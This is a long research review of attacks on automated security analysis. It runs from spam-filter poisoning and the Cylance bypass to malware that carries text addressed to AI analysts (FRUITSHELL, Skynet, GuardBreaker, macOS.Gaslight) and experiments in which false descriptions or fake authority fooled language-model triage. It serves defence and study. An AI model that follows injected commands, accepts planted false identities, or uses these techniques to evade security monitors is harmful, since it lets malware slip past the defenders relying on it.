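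In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek estimated how many words this would take. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled and tested them on another 10,000. One filter used naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, which also adds up word weights but learns them differently. They set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high figure that they attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes.

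Adding random dictionary words to spam backfired because spammers had already been doing it, and the filters had learned to associate those words with spam. When Lowd and Meek chose words more carefully from public collections of text, without feedback from the filter, 150 words or fewer were enough to get half of the blocked spam through. An attacker who could send test messages and see the filter's decisions needed only 30 words. The figures for attacks without feedback were calculated from the filters' word weights, so they are estimates for a typical message.

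The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, but it gave some words much more extreme weights. Adding its most innocent word moved a typical blocked message 63% of the way to being let through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. A filter that is more accurate on ordinary mail can therefore still give an attacker more effective words to add, which is a reason not to treat a model's score on unmanipulated files as a measure of its resistance to attack.

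In preliminary tests, Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining, with extra weight on the newest messages, was effective against these attacks. As spammers use a word more often, it becomes weaker evidence that a message is legitimate. This defence needs a steady supply of correctly labelled attacks, and spam filters had one because users report spam.

Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviewed this and other work and noted that random and common words work poorly against naive Bayes. In another experiment it covered, added words made the filter more likely to classify any message as spam, so it misclassified more legitimate mail. The researchers who ran that experiment proposed treating a word as neutral unless an attacker would have trouble guessing whether it belonged to the recipient's vocabulary. The same principle of discounting evidence according to how easily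 an attacker could supply it applies equally well to the strings in a program.

### Harmless strings and the Cylance classifier

Cylance's antivirus product, CylancePROTECT, used a neural network to score programs as malicious or benign. In July 2019, researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber announced that they could change the score by attaching harmless text to a malicious file, without altering the malicious code. The text was strings from a video game, according to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance’s AI-based AV solution by masking malware*.

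Skylight reported that its bypass worked for all of the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019 and for nearly 90% of a larger set of 384. One of the researchers told SearchSecurity that the analysis, the method and the write-up took about a week in total (*Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*). The team did not contact the vendor before publishing, because they did not regard the finding as a software vulnerability.

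Cylance's parent company, BlackBerry (2019), confirmed the problem but said the technique was not a universal bypass and affected one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports a 50% success rate from Cylance's internal tests and an outside figure of about 85%, and concludes that an attacker would need little effort in either case. BlackBerry was right that misleading one component does not defeat every layer of a product, but even at 50%, an unskilled attacker could expect to succeed after a few attempts with different malware.

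Cylance released a fix on 21 July, three days after the announcement. It had three parts:

- Checks in the software that reads the file now looked for signs that somebody had manipulated the features and kept these from affecting the score.
- A change to the model let it detect when certain features counted for too much.
- Cylance removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

The CERT Coordination Center expected this to stop the published strings from working and make similar ones harder to find. It expected the general problem to be hard to solve, because attackers could almost certainly still manipulate the remaining features. It inferred this from attacks on other neural networks, such as those for face recognition, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files made deception harder. It advised security companies to keep using signatures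 and rules alongside machine learning.

### Why a working program is harder to change than a list of numbers

Much of the research on fooling neural networks has used images. A classifier receives an image as a list of pixel values. An attacker can change any of those values slightly and still have a valid image.

A malware classifier also works on a list of numbers, such as counts and sizes, but it computes them from a program. An attacker who knows which numbers to change also needs a program that produces the new numbers and still does its job. There may be no such program, or the edit that changes one number may change several others.

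Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues set this out formally in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2020). They distinguish the "feature space", which contains the lists of numbers, from the "problem space", which contains the real programs. To succeed, a change in the problem space must be one the attacker can make. It must also preserve the program's behaviour, survive any clean-up the defender does before analysis, and look plausible to someone who inspects it.

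Moser and colleagues' tests of their obfuscation tool give some idea of how often rewriting breaks a program. Of 774 rewritten Linux programs, 11 crashed. Of 13 Windows programs, two worked only partly. The rewritten Calculator, for example, gave correct answers but crashed when dividing by zero. These failure rates are low, but the tool only had to keep the programs working, without also reaching a particular classifier score. The researchers also could not prove that the programs that ran behaved correctly in every situation.

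Skylight's method avoided most of this difficulty because the strings it added were not part of the working code and so could not break it. A program's author can change the comments, names and unused strings that reach an AI analyst just as freely. A defender can reduce that freedom by discounting material that doesn't affect what the program does, although identifying such material is itself an analysis problem.

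### How well language models read obfuscated code

Obfuscation slowed human readers and confused disassemblers, but some simple forms give language models less trouble. Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, gave seven models short functions in four programming languages and asked for a working translation into Python. They then repeated the task with versions obfuscated using five methods, which included replacing meaningful names, adding code that never runs, and removing comments and spacing. In a third condition, each model first tried to restore the obfuscated code and then translated the result.

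| Model | Correct from original code | Correct from obfuscated code | Correct after the model restored the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9% | 90.0% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 88.3% | 90.5% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 76.5% | 73.0% | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 71.8% | 59.6% | 61.8% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.1% | 48.9% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | 53.9% | 67.2% | 56.5% |
| CodeLlama-70B | 16.8% | 15.2% | 3.8% |

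The two strongest models' scores hardly changed, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's fell by 12 percentage points. One weaker model did much better on obfuscated code, and the larger CodeLlama did far worse than the smaller one. Obfuscation is unlikely to explain either result, so the scores probably also reflect other things, such as whether a model put its answer in the required format.

Restoring the code first reduced accuracy for six of the seven models. Among the functions GPT-4.1 could translate in their original form, restoration fixed 69.8% of the failures caused by obfuscation but broke 8.4% of the translations the model had got right despite it. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell overall because there were many more correct translations than failures. A pipeline that automatically "cleans" code before analysis can therefore do more harm than good, at least when the same model does the cleaning.

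These tests were much easier than reading malware. The functions were short programming exercises, and the input could include the exercise's description of what the function should do, whereas malware seldom comes with an accurate description. The obfuscation also applied to source code, but an analyst often has only a binary.

Results for binaries have been worse. Radey, West and Fawaz (2026), in *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems*, cite an earlier study of LLM4Decompile, a family of open models trained as decompilers. Two common kinds of obfuscation, which disguise the order in which a program's parts run, each cut its success rate by more than 70%. LLM4Decompile is older and more specialised than today's leading models, so this figure is weak evidence of how they would perform. Radey and colleagues also note that many studies exclude obfuscated binaries.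 Published accuracy figures for AI reverse engineering may therefore be too optimistic for malware, which is often obfuscated.

Program analysis can help language models recover some of what obfuscation hides. Feng and Saha (2025), in *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?*, trained three models to turn obfuscated C programs back into readable ones. They obfuscated 170 programs in four ways each, for 680 variants. Some versions of the models also received the results of symbolic execution, a technique that works out which inputs lead a program down each path. With that information, all three models produced more code that compiled and behaved like the original. GPT-4.1-mini did best overall.

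This result is encouraging but probably overstates the benefit for malware analysis. Feng and Saha ran the symbolic execution on the original, unobfuscated programs, which a malware analyst does not have. They also excluded programs with too many possible paths for the technique to handle, and obfuscation tends to multiply paths.

Standard reverse-engineering tools let a model examine a binary directly, but the model still has to understand what it finds. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave nine models from the Claude and GPT-5 families disassemblers, decompilers and debuggers, and set them 88 reverse-engineering puzzles from hacking competitions. Each puzzle hides a secret string that a player can normally find only by working out the program's logic. They also tracked the models' progress through eight stages, from identifying the file type to producing the answer.

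On the hard puzzles, the models usually recovered the program's structure but failed to understand what it did. Few of these runs succeeded with more time, persistence or reasoning effort. Newer, larger and more expensive models were not reliably better, although the choice of model affected results more than the prompt did. Some successes involved little analysis, since the models could produce certain answers from the puzzle's description alone, presumably because they had seen published solutions in training.

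Benkraouda and colleagues did not compare obfuscated and plain versions of the same puzzle, so their results do not isolate the effect of obfuscation. None of these four papers measured whether obfuscation changes a model's verdict on malware. The effect on verdicts could be smaller than the loss in translation or decompilation, because a model may recognise a program as malicious from one revealing function without understanding the rest. It could also be larger if the obfuscation hides that function.

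## Malware written for AI readers, 2024 to 2026

Obfuscation makes a program harder for any reader to follow. Since January 2025 at the latest, some malware authors have also added readable text that does nothing on the victim's computer and is meant only for language models that examine the file. Security companies have published at least eight such cases. In the three earliest-dated cases, the author wanted the model to judge the file harmless. Later authors mostly tried something else, such as making the model refuse the task, filling its context window, or casting doubt on whether its session still worked.

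### Requests for a clean verdict

The oldest package involved is eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2. Its author published it on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript software, disguised as an extension to a popular code-checking tool. Installing it ran a script that sent the attacker the machine's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys. Koi Security, a company that screens software packages, found a string in version 1.2.1 that the program never uses. In it, the author asked the reader to forget everything it knew and said the code was legitimate and had been tested internally.

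The Hacker News reported the find in December 2025 and dated the package's upload to February 2024, but the text may be much newer. On 20 February 2024, a scanner run by the Open Source Security Foundation flagged version 1.1.6 as malicious, and the attacker kept publishing versions up to 1.2.1. Koi does not give a release date for 1.2.1, so the author may have written the text at any time between February 2024 and late 2025. If the text dates from late in that period, at least two of the other cases are older.

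Koi does not know whether the text ever fooled a security tool. The package stayed available for nearly two years, and no vulnerability database flagged its last version, but the text may not be the reason. The databases had recorded only version 1.1.6, and npm never removed the package. The text was meant to prevent detection, but it triggered the alert in Koi's own scanner.

Fetterman regards FRUITSHELL as the first malware of this kind. The copy Fetterman links to has January 2025 in its file name. FRUITSHELL is a short script for PowerShell, the command language built into Windows, and it lets an attacker run commands remotely on the victim's machine. In a comment at the top, the author addressed AI models by name, told them they need not analyse the file, and described it as a prime number generator. The script contains no code for generating prime numbers, so a model could detect the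 lie by comparing the comment with the code.

Google's threat intelligence group reported that attackers were using FRUITSHELL. In an article on Google's findings, Assured (2025) describes it as publicly available, so whoever wrote the comment may not have been involved in the attacks.

The next case is a program its author named Skynet. An anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded it to VirusTotal in early June 2025, and Check Point Research published an analysis on 25 June. Skynet combines older anti-analysis methods with instructions to an AI model. It checks for signs of a virtual machine, partly through the network adapter check that had dropped out of common use by 2020, and it contains branches whose outcome never changes, which make the code harder to follow. In one string, the author told the model to ignore its earlier instructions, act as a calculator and reply that it had found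 no malware.

Check Point's researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both ignored the request and continued the analysis. The researchers claim only that the attack fails against some models, and two tests cannot rule out that it would work against others.

Skynet was also barely a working attack. It sets up resources that it never uses and prints the data it collects instead of sending it to anyone. Hendrik de Bruin, who heads a security consulting unit at Check Point, told The Stack that it was definitely not at the level of a state-backed group. The researchers could only guess why the malware's author had included the text, suggesting practical interest, technical curiosity, a personal statement, or all three.

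### Text meant to provoke a refusal

To get a clean verdict, an attacker must make the model accept a false claim or follow an instruction, but neither is needed to cause a refusal. Guardrails react to forbidden subjects, and some may do so even when the subject appears only in the evidence. The safety layer could therefore block the answer even if the model correctly treats the text as part of a suspicious file. Fetterman's rule of treating such text only as evidence does not solve this problem.

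The Hades campaign spread malware through packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. According to ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026), the security company Socket found packages in which fake system instructions and forbidden content preceded the malicious JavaScript. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) relays a matching description from June and adds that the forbidden content concerned nuclear and biological weapons. The malware's author put all of this text in a comment, which a computer skips when it runs the script. A pipeline that sends the beginning of a file to a model would send the comment first.

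Another company, StepSecurity, found a plainer text in the same campaign, in which the attacker told any model reading the file to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean. The campaign therefore had two aims, a refusal and a clean verdict.

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) mentions that leaked code from Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through software packages, contained a special string intended to stop Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from analysing it. The string was meant for one company's product, so it is a narrower example than text about weapons, which might trip the guardrails of many models. SentinelLABS gives the case half a sentence, without a date or a test result, so it is evidence of little more than an attempt.

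The clearest example from a real attack is GuardBreaker, a technique that ESET, a Slovak security company, named and described on 10 September 2026. UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, attacked a target in Ukraine with a script that installs MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses to bring in more malware. One comment in the script is a request for help building a nuclear weapon. ESET concludes that the group wanted an AI scanner to refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code.

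ESET also infers that the group was allowing for an AI system among the target's defences. The group does pay attention to analysts' tools, since its malware in other recent attacks checked whether programs such as the disassembler IDA were running. But the comment would work just as well against a researcher who pastes a captured script into a chatbot, or against a public scanning service. Adding it took almost no effort, so whoever did so need only have thought that an AI might read the script, without knowing of one at the target.

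A refusal may also attract attention. A model has little reason to refuse to analyze a script that only downloads and installs a program, so a harness that records refusals can treat an unexpected one as a warning.

### Exhaustion, and doubt about the session

Socket also found an npm package whose main file repeated a chatbot's stock phrase of agreement tens of thousands of times before the malicious script. According to ESET, the package's author hoped to use up the model's context window so that the model could not practically analyze the script. Ptacek and Newsham described the same approach against network intrusion detectors in 1998.

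Whether this works depends on how much of the file the harness sends to the model and how it handles files that are too long. Tens of thousands of copies might overflow a small context window, but they would probably fit into the million tokens that Gemini already accepted in 2025. Ordinary software can also easily find and remove exact repetition before the model reads anything. The attack is more of a problem for a pipeline that reads only the first part of each file, because the decoy can push the evidence past the cutoff without filling the window.

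The most elaborate text of the eight is in macOS.Gaslight, a program that steals browser data, command histories and the file where macOS keeps saved passwords. Somebody uploaded it to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, noticed it in early June, after Apple had added it to the malware list built into macOS. SentinelLABS has high confidence that it belongs to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea, partly because Apple's rule for the file belongs to a family of rules that SentinelLABS associates with North Korean malware.

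The 3.5-kilobyte text consists of 38 fabricated system messages, formatted like those a harness might produce. Some report that access has expired or that the machine has run out of memory or disk space. Others report a series of failed operations or give false warnings about security flaws. SentinelLABS concludes that the author wanted the model to abandon the analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue.

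Skynet contained an order for the model to change its task. macOS.Gaslight instead contained apparent reasons for the model to stop, which a model might accept even if it has learned to ignore orders in a file. But most of these reasons are easy to check from outside the model, because the harness records whether a session has expired or memory has run out. A model that sees only the prompt has no such record to compare them with.

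SentinelLABS advises developers to treat the contents of samples as hostile and to be prepared to keep them out of the model entirely. Withholding the whole sample is hard when the AI analyst's job is to read it. It is more practical to leave out particular pieces of a file, such as a long block of text that the program never uses.

In late June, a month after the upload, none of VirusTotal's static engines recognised macOS.Gaslight. The 38 messages do not explain this, because conventional engines do not follow instructions in a file. The macOS program that Code Insight caught in October 2025 also had no detections at first.

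### Dates, suspects and evidence of effect

| Case | Known dates | Suspected author | Apparent aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2 | Package flagged February 2024; text reported December 2025 | Unknown npm user | Clean verdict |
| FRUITSHELL | January 2025, from a file name; in press reports by November 2025 | Unknown; publicly available script | Clean verdict |
| Skynet | Uploaded and reported June 2025 | Unknown | Clean verdict, if serious |
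| macOS.Gaslight | Uploaded May 2026; reported June 2026 | Group aligned with North Korea | Doubt about the session |
| Shai-Hulud | Reported by June 2026 | Not named by SentinelLABS | Refusal by Claude Code |
| Hades | Reported by June 2026 | Not named by ESET or SentinelLABS | Refusal; clean verdict |
| npm package with repeated text | Reported by September 2026 | Not named by ESET | Exhaustion |
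| GuardBreaker | Reported September 2026 | UAC-0099, aligned with Russia | Refusal |

The clearest change over these years is in who uses such text. In June 2025 the best-known example was an unfinished program that its discoverers could not take entirely seriously. By September 2026 researchers had attributed two cases to state-aligned groups. The texts did not become steadily more sophisticated. An experienced group used GuardBreaker's comment in a real operation, but the comment is about as simple as FRUITSHELL's.

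There is little evidence that this text affects AI scanners. Koi does not know whether the text it found worked, and the text Check Point found failed in both of its tests. SentinelLABS and ESET infer the malware author's aim from the text itself. This is reasonable, since a request for weapons advice would not be in a download script by accident, but it does not show how a scanner responded.

### What Talos counted

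Talos, the threat research group at the network equipment company Cisco, looked for such text across many files. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes the group's search tool. CAIRN searches information that other systems have already extracted, such as strings, sandbox records and antivirus labels, and never downloads or runs the suspicious files themselves. It uses up to 24 filters for different signs of AI use, one of which looks for text explicitly addressed to AI analysis systems.

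The 84 samples that Fetterman reported in October 2026 belong to only four malware families: FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. *Making sure the checks get printed* (Cadieux, 2026), published in Talos's newsletter, adds that both simple and sophisticated malware now contains text written for AI readers, and that some of this text targets specific language models. MANTLEMAZE, for instance, also exploits flawed drivers to disable security software from inside the operating system's kernel. Misleading AI analysts is one of several measures it uses, and the malware would still be dangerous without it.

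Eighty-four files is very few compared with the more than one billion that VirusTotal would have received over the same 19 months at its current rate. One author can also produce many versions of the same program, so the number of people who independently thought of writing to an AI analyst could be close to the number of malware families.

The reuse of FRUITSHELL's comment is better evidence that the idea is spreading. In the 15 months after FRUITSHELL first appeared on VirusTotal, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four distinct actors. Fetterman says none of the nine is a variant of FRUITSHELL, so their authors copied only its comment. Some of the scripts were considerably more advanced than FRUITSHELL.

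Check Point Research had observed in 2025 that malware authors are conservative, and that many tricks appear in one program and then vanish. This comment was reused, but that is poor evidence that it works, because copying a comment takes seconds and the copier may never learn how any model responded. The reuse does show that several attackers thought the comment was worth the small effort of copying it.

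Verbatim copies are the easiest kind of reuse to find. An attacker who borrowed the idea but wrote new text would be harder to connect to FRUITSHELL, so nine is a minimum for the comment's influence.

### The 35% result

Talos also tested the captured techniques on language models. According to Fetterman, the best of them steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. Cadieux gives the same figure for the techniques in general. Fetterman's version is more precise, and it implies that the other techniques succeeded less often.

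Both summaries give the percentage but omit the models tested, the number of runs, the instructions the models received, and the definition of a favourable outcome. Any of these could greatly change what the percentage means. A favourable outcome might include only a "benign" verdict, or it might also include a refusal or a milder description. A test on a small, old model would be weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026, and a harness that labels the sample as untrusted data might do better than one that pastes it in without a label.

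The size of the effect depends mostly on how often the models would have given a favourable answer without the injected text. In the test by Choi and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 30% of malicious programs that nobody had manipulated. If a model like that gave a favourable answer in 35% of runs with injected text, the text might account for only five percentage points. The word "steered" suggests that Talos counted changes from what the models would otherwise have concluded, which would make the effect much larger, but the summaries do not confirm this.

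Even so, Talos found that at least some captured texts can work on at least some models, although such attacks had failed in Check Point's tests. The best techniques failed in about two-thirds of runs, so attackers cannot rely on them to get past an AI analyst. A one-in-three success rate can still be worthwhile if the attempt is free and the text does not give the file away when it fails.

### Readable text is not always recognisable

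Talos expects text addressed to AI analysts to expose the file that contains it. Fetterman argues that such text must always be plaintext and is therefore always detectable. Cadieux accordingly advises security teams to treat commands addressed to analysis systems as suspicious. Koi's experience supports this advice, since the injected text led its scanner to a version that no vulnerability database had flagged.

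The first half of Fetterman's argument is nearly right. A language model can respond only to text that reaches it in readable form. But that text may be unreadable in the original file, because a pipeline may unpack a program or run it in a sandbox before the model sees the results. A defender who relies on this property should therefore check the text about to enter the prompt as well as the original file.

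The second half does not follow from the first. A detector that has access to a piece of text still has to recognise it as hostile. That is easy for FRUITSHELL's comment, which mentions AI by name and makes a request. It is harder for some of the other documented texts:

- GuardBreaker's comment concerns weapons and has nothing to do with malware analysis, so a search for instructions about the verdict would miss it.
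- The repeated phrase in the npm package contains no instruction at all. Its length and repetition give it away.
- Many of the messages in macOS.Gaslight resemble ordinary error messages, which a great deal of harmless software contains.

Now that researchers have published these, a defender can write a separate check for each. Fetterman's claim is stronger because it covers texts that nobody has seen yet. False descriptions that do not address an AI, such as the false product identities in laboratory experiments, are the hardest to recognise. Only comparing them with the code or with outside evidence can expose them.

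Harmless files can also contain recognisable text. A legitimate AI product may include instructions to a language model, and a security company's test files may include exact copies of known attacks. Sandbox checks raised the same problem, though they are probably much more common in harmless programs than text addressed to AI analysts. Even a low rate of such text could produce many false alarms, so Cadieux's wording, "a suspicious signal", is about right.

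### What nobody caught

All these cases involve files that somebody noticed, often because of the text itself. Koi trained its scanner to look for attempts to manipulate AI tools, and CAIRN's filter looks for text that openly addresses them. Both methods are more likely to find blunt attempts. If a subtler text had led a model to label a file benign, the file might never have reached a researcher. The yearly malware collections of Maffia and colleagues had a similar gap.

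The same gap would exist if there were no successful attacks, so it does not show that many have gone undetected. Some captured files may also make the threat look larger than it is, because people upload experiments and jokes to VirusTotal as well as malware from real attacks. Skynet could be any of these. Most of those who found the files also sell products meant to stop such attacks, which gives them a reason to publicise even a clumsy attempt.

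A captured sample can show that its author expected an AI to read it and what the author hoped the AI would do. Proving that the attempt succeeded would require a defender's records of the verdicts a working system gave on the file with and without the text meant for the AI.

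## Experiments on AI triage of program files and security logs

Laboratory experiments can test whether text aimed at an AI analyst changes its verdicts, something researchers cannot learn from captured malware alone. Two 2026 studies tested this, one with program files and the other with server logs. In both, plain orders to call the evidence harmless changed no verdicts, while false information about the evidence changed most of at least one model's verdicts.

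### Commanding a model and misinforming it

An attacker can command a model by telling it to do something other than its task, such as ignoring its instructions or returning a particular verdict. An attacker can also misinform the model by supplying false material for the task without changing the task itself. A misinformed model still analyzes the evidence and explains its answer, as its developer asked, but the answer is wrong because some of the evidence is false.

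Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Binaries Talk Back*, makes a similar distinction, which helps explain why misinformation is harder to stop. Text inside a suspicious file never has the authority to direct the analysis, so a developer can safely have the model ignore every command it finds there. But the same text has some value as evidence, because strings and product details often reveal what a program is. Deciding how far to trust a description therefore takes judgment in each case.

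Misinformation is also the older method. Harmless-looking text misled naive Bayes spam filters and the Cylance classifier, neither of which could follow instructions.

### A false identity for malicious programs

Choi and colleagues assumed an attacker who can modify a finished program but may not change what it does. The attacker can see the analyst's answer, but not the developer's instructions or the inside of the model. The researchers added a small block of text that the computer never executes. This text falsely described the program as a legitimate security product and its suspicious features as normal for such a product. The researchers left those features visible and showed each modified file to each model once.

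For the main test, Choi and colleagues used the 35 Windows programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had recognised as malicious before any change. Their main measures use a scale that runs from benign through unknown and suspicious to malicious:

- The strict success rate is the share of files that moved from malicious all the way to benign.
- The soft success rate is the share that moved from malicious to any lower verdict.
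- The mean shift is the average number of steps down the scale, from 0 (no change) to 3 (every file became benign).

The mean shift on the Windows files was 2.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.80 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 0.43 for Claude Opus 4.7. The published rates correspond to these counts:

| Model | Windows files called benign (of 35) | Windows files called suspicious or unknown | Windows files still called malicious | Linux files changed to benign (of 40) | Linux files lowered to suspicious or unknown |
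|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 15 | 20 | 0 | 3 |

Gemini's result is too large to be chance. When Choi and colleagues repeated the test on the same files as part of a defence experiment, the verdict on 29 of the 35 changed to benign. The content of the added text also mattered, not just its presence. In an earlier comparison of three false descriptions, the strict success rate ranged from 40.0% to 82.9%.

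They compared the three descriptions on the same 35 files, with Gemini alone, and used the most successful one in the main experiment. This probably inflates Gemini's figure only slightly, because the descriptions' success rates were so far apart. But they didn't test the descriptions on GPT or Claude before choosing one, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the three models.

The figures for GPT and Claude are also flawed because Choi and colleagues counted a "downgrade" whenever either model gave a modified file a lower verdict than Gemini had given the unmodified version. GPT may never have called some of those files malicious, even before the change. The paper's confidence results list nine files that GPT called suspicious both before and after the change. If those nine are among the 35, at most 16 of GPT's 25 apparent downgrades were real. For Claude, the same correction removes only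 one of 15. Neither model called any file benign, and the text did lower some verdicts, but the published rates of 71.4% and 42.9% are too high as measures of the text's effect.

When Claude kept its malicious verdict, it often used the false identity as evidence against the file. It noted that legitimate products rarely contain text defending themselves to reverse engineers, and it checked whether the program's features matched the product it claimed to be. In small pilot tests, Choi and colleagues' other modifications also made some files look more suspicious. An attacker who misinforms a model therefore risks confirming that the file is malicious if the model recognises the lie.

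The Linux and Windows rates are not strictly comparable, because the Linux rates are based on all 40 files and the Windows rates only on files that Gemini had recognised. Choi and colleagues attribute the weaker effect on Linux files to what the samples did. The Windows samples did things that a security product might plausibly do, while many of the Linux samples looked like malware that takes over routers and other small devices. This explanation is reasonable, but the two sets also differed in malware family and file format, and the experiment did not separate these possible causes.

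#### The test of plain commands

The contrast with commands rests on one comparison. Choi and colleagues report that text openly ordering Gemini to change its verdict did not produce a benign verdict for any of the same 35 files. Using the same model and files is good design, but this control is the most important in the study and the least documented. The result appears in the paper's introduction without a table, and the researchers do not say how many commands they tried or whether any verdict dropped to suspicious. Check Point Research's two tests of Skynet are consistent with this result, since neither model followed Skynet's command.

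#### What running the programs might add

This experiment covers static analysis only. The added text cannot change what a program does when it runs, so a sandbox would still record the files the program opened and the servers it contacted. That record would probably help, but it might not be enough, because genuine security software also monitors other programs and reports to a remote server. A model that had accepted the false identity could attribute the recorded behaviour to security software. Choi and colleagues do not claim that the method defeats a sandbox. They did not run the modified programs to confirm that they still worked, relying instead on having left the executable parts untouched.

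### False authority and forged structure in server logs

Pandey and Bhujang assumed an outsider who can only send traffic to the defender's public servers. The outsider knows that a language model reads the logs but doesn't know the model's instructions.

The researchers generated 200 log entries for each of three tasks, 120 of them malicious. The malicious entries covered six kinds of attack, including attempts to guess passwords and to run commands through a web form. To each malicious entry they added text in one randomly chosen field that an outsider could control. GPT-4o mini then labelled the entries, summarised them, or recommended a response. With no defences in place, the added text succeeded at these rates:

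| Added text | Malicious entries labelled benign | Failed summaries | Unsafe recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| False claim of authority | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Forged structure | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Command made to look like encoded data | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With 120 malicious entries per test, the margin of error is about seven to nine percentage points, so the large differences are not due to chance. The bottom row also serves as a rough control, because the model made no errors on entries with the disguised commands. This suggests that it would have handled nearly all the entries correctly if nobody had tampered with them.

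"False claim of authority" means text that pretends to come from someone on the defender's security team. "Forged structure" means text that imitates the formatting a system uses to separate evidence from finished analysis, so that the attacker's words look like the system's own output. Both went beyond misinformation, because the false claims of authority also told the model what to do and the forged structure included a ready-made verdict. The 68% result therefore shows that GPT-4o mini would follow an instruction with false credentials, although it ignored the same kind of instruction without them. Choi and colleagues' description of a program as harmless contains no order, so it is a clearer example of misinformation alone.

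Plain commands had begun to fail only recently. Pandey and Bhujang also wrote a simple simulator of an AI analyst, based on earlier prompt injection research, which predicted that plain commands would hide 92% of malicious entries. In fact, they hid none. Model developers had probably trained specifically against the best-known commands by then, and results from a few years earlier no longer described how models behaved.

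All of this evidence comes from one small model and from log entries that a program generated from templates. In real systems, logging software shortens long fields, changes their format and mixes in product-specific details, any of which could damage the added text or make it harder to notice. *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster by Seymour at the hacker conference DEF CON 34, describes a test in a real company's log pipeline that traced which fields survive to reach an AI agent and which agents the text can then influence. The published abstract gives no success rates.

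### How a summary fails without a wrong label

When a model labels a log entry, it chooses from a few possible answers, and anyone who knows the truth can check its choice. To write a summary, it has to decide which events are important, how strongly to describe them and what to leave out, and each of those decisions can hide an attack.

Suppose a log entry shows a visitor requesting a product page and, in the same request, trying to extract the customer database. A summary might report that an outside visitor requested a product page and the server replied normally. Both statements are true and neither contains a verdict, but someone who reads only the summary will not learn about the attack.

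Pandey and Bhujang counted a summary as a failure if it accepted the attacker's instruction, left out the attack, or concluded that the activity was harmless when the log contradicted this. They reported zero explicit benign labels for forged structure, but they probably counted only formal labels, because the one failed summary they print says the traffic had been classified as benign.

Omissions are harder to measure than wrong labels because two careful analysts can summarize the same event differently, and someone has to decide when a softer description becomes misleading. The 96% figure depends on that decision more than the 68% figure does. Even a much stricter definition of "misleading" would probably leave a large effect, since the disguised commands produced no failures under the same scoring rules.

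### Newer models and attempts at replication

GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro were old by late 2026. The closest replication on newer models, Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), tested Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small and cheap model, and the much stronger Gemini 4. Canale simulated a 200-person company whose computers produced 35 kinds of log. Conventional software combined suspicious events into alerts, and the model could close each alert as harmless or leave it for a human analyst. Canale instructed the model to treat every field as untrusted data.

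Fixed commands in the logs caused flash-lite to close only one case and Gemini 4 none. Canale then had another model write false, innocent-sounding explanations for the attacker's actions, see the verdict, and try again if the case stayed open. On the first attempt, flash-lite closed 22% of the attacks it had not already dismissed, and Gemini 4 closed 17% of those it had not already dismissed. With up to eight attempts, flash-lite closed 56%. The attacking model had at most four attempts per case against Gemini 4, and those after the first closed no more cases.

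This agrees with the two earlier studies and suggests that a stronger model resists misinformation better but is not immune to it. But the 17% amounts to about four attacks out of 24, and some of those could be due to chance, because Gemini 4 does not always give the same answer to the same prompt. In another of Canale's tests, it closed one attack on a second reading with no added text. The explanations may also have worked better than the commands partly because a model wrote each explanation for a particular case, while the commands were fixed.

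The model's ordinary mistakes were at least as serious. In this simulation, when no one was trying to mislead it, Gemini 4 closed 21 of the 59 alerts that showed part of a real attack. As a result, 12 of the 39 attacks that the earlier software had detected, about a third, disappeared from the analysts' queue. With flash-lite, 17 of the 39 disappeared.

#### Studies in which commands worked

Other recent work shows that current models do not always ignore commands. In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a set of 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained text meant to influence a model. Across three production models without special defences, the text succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. That average covers attacks with different aims, including hiding activity, raising false alarms, extracting information and taking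 control of the output. It therefore can't be compared directly with Pandey and Bhujang's zero, which concerns one kind of command and one kind of answer, but it is still far too high to fit a general rule that commands fail.

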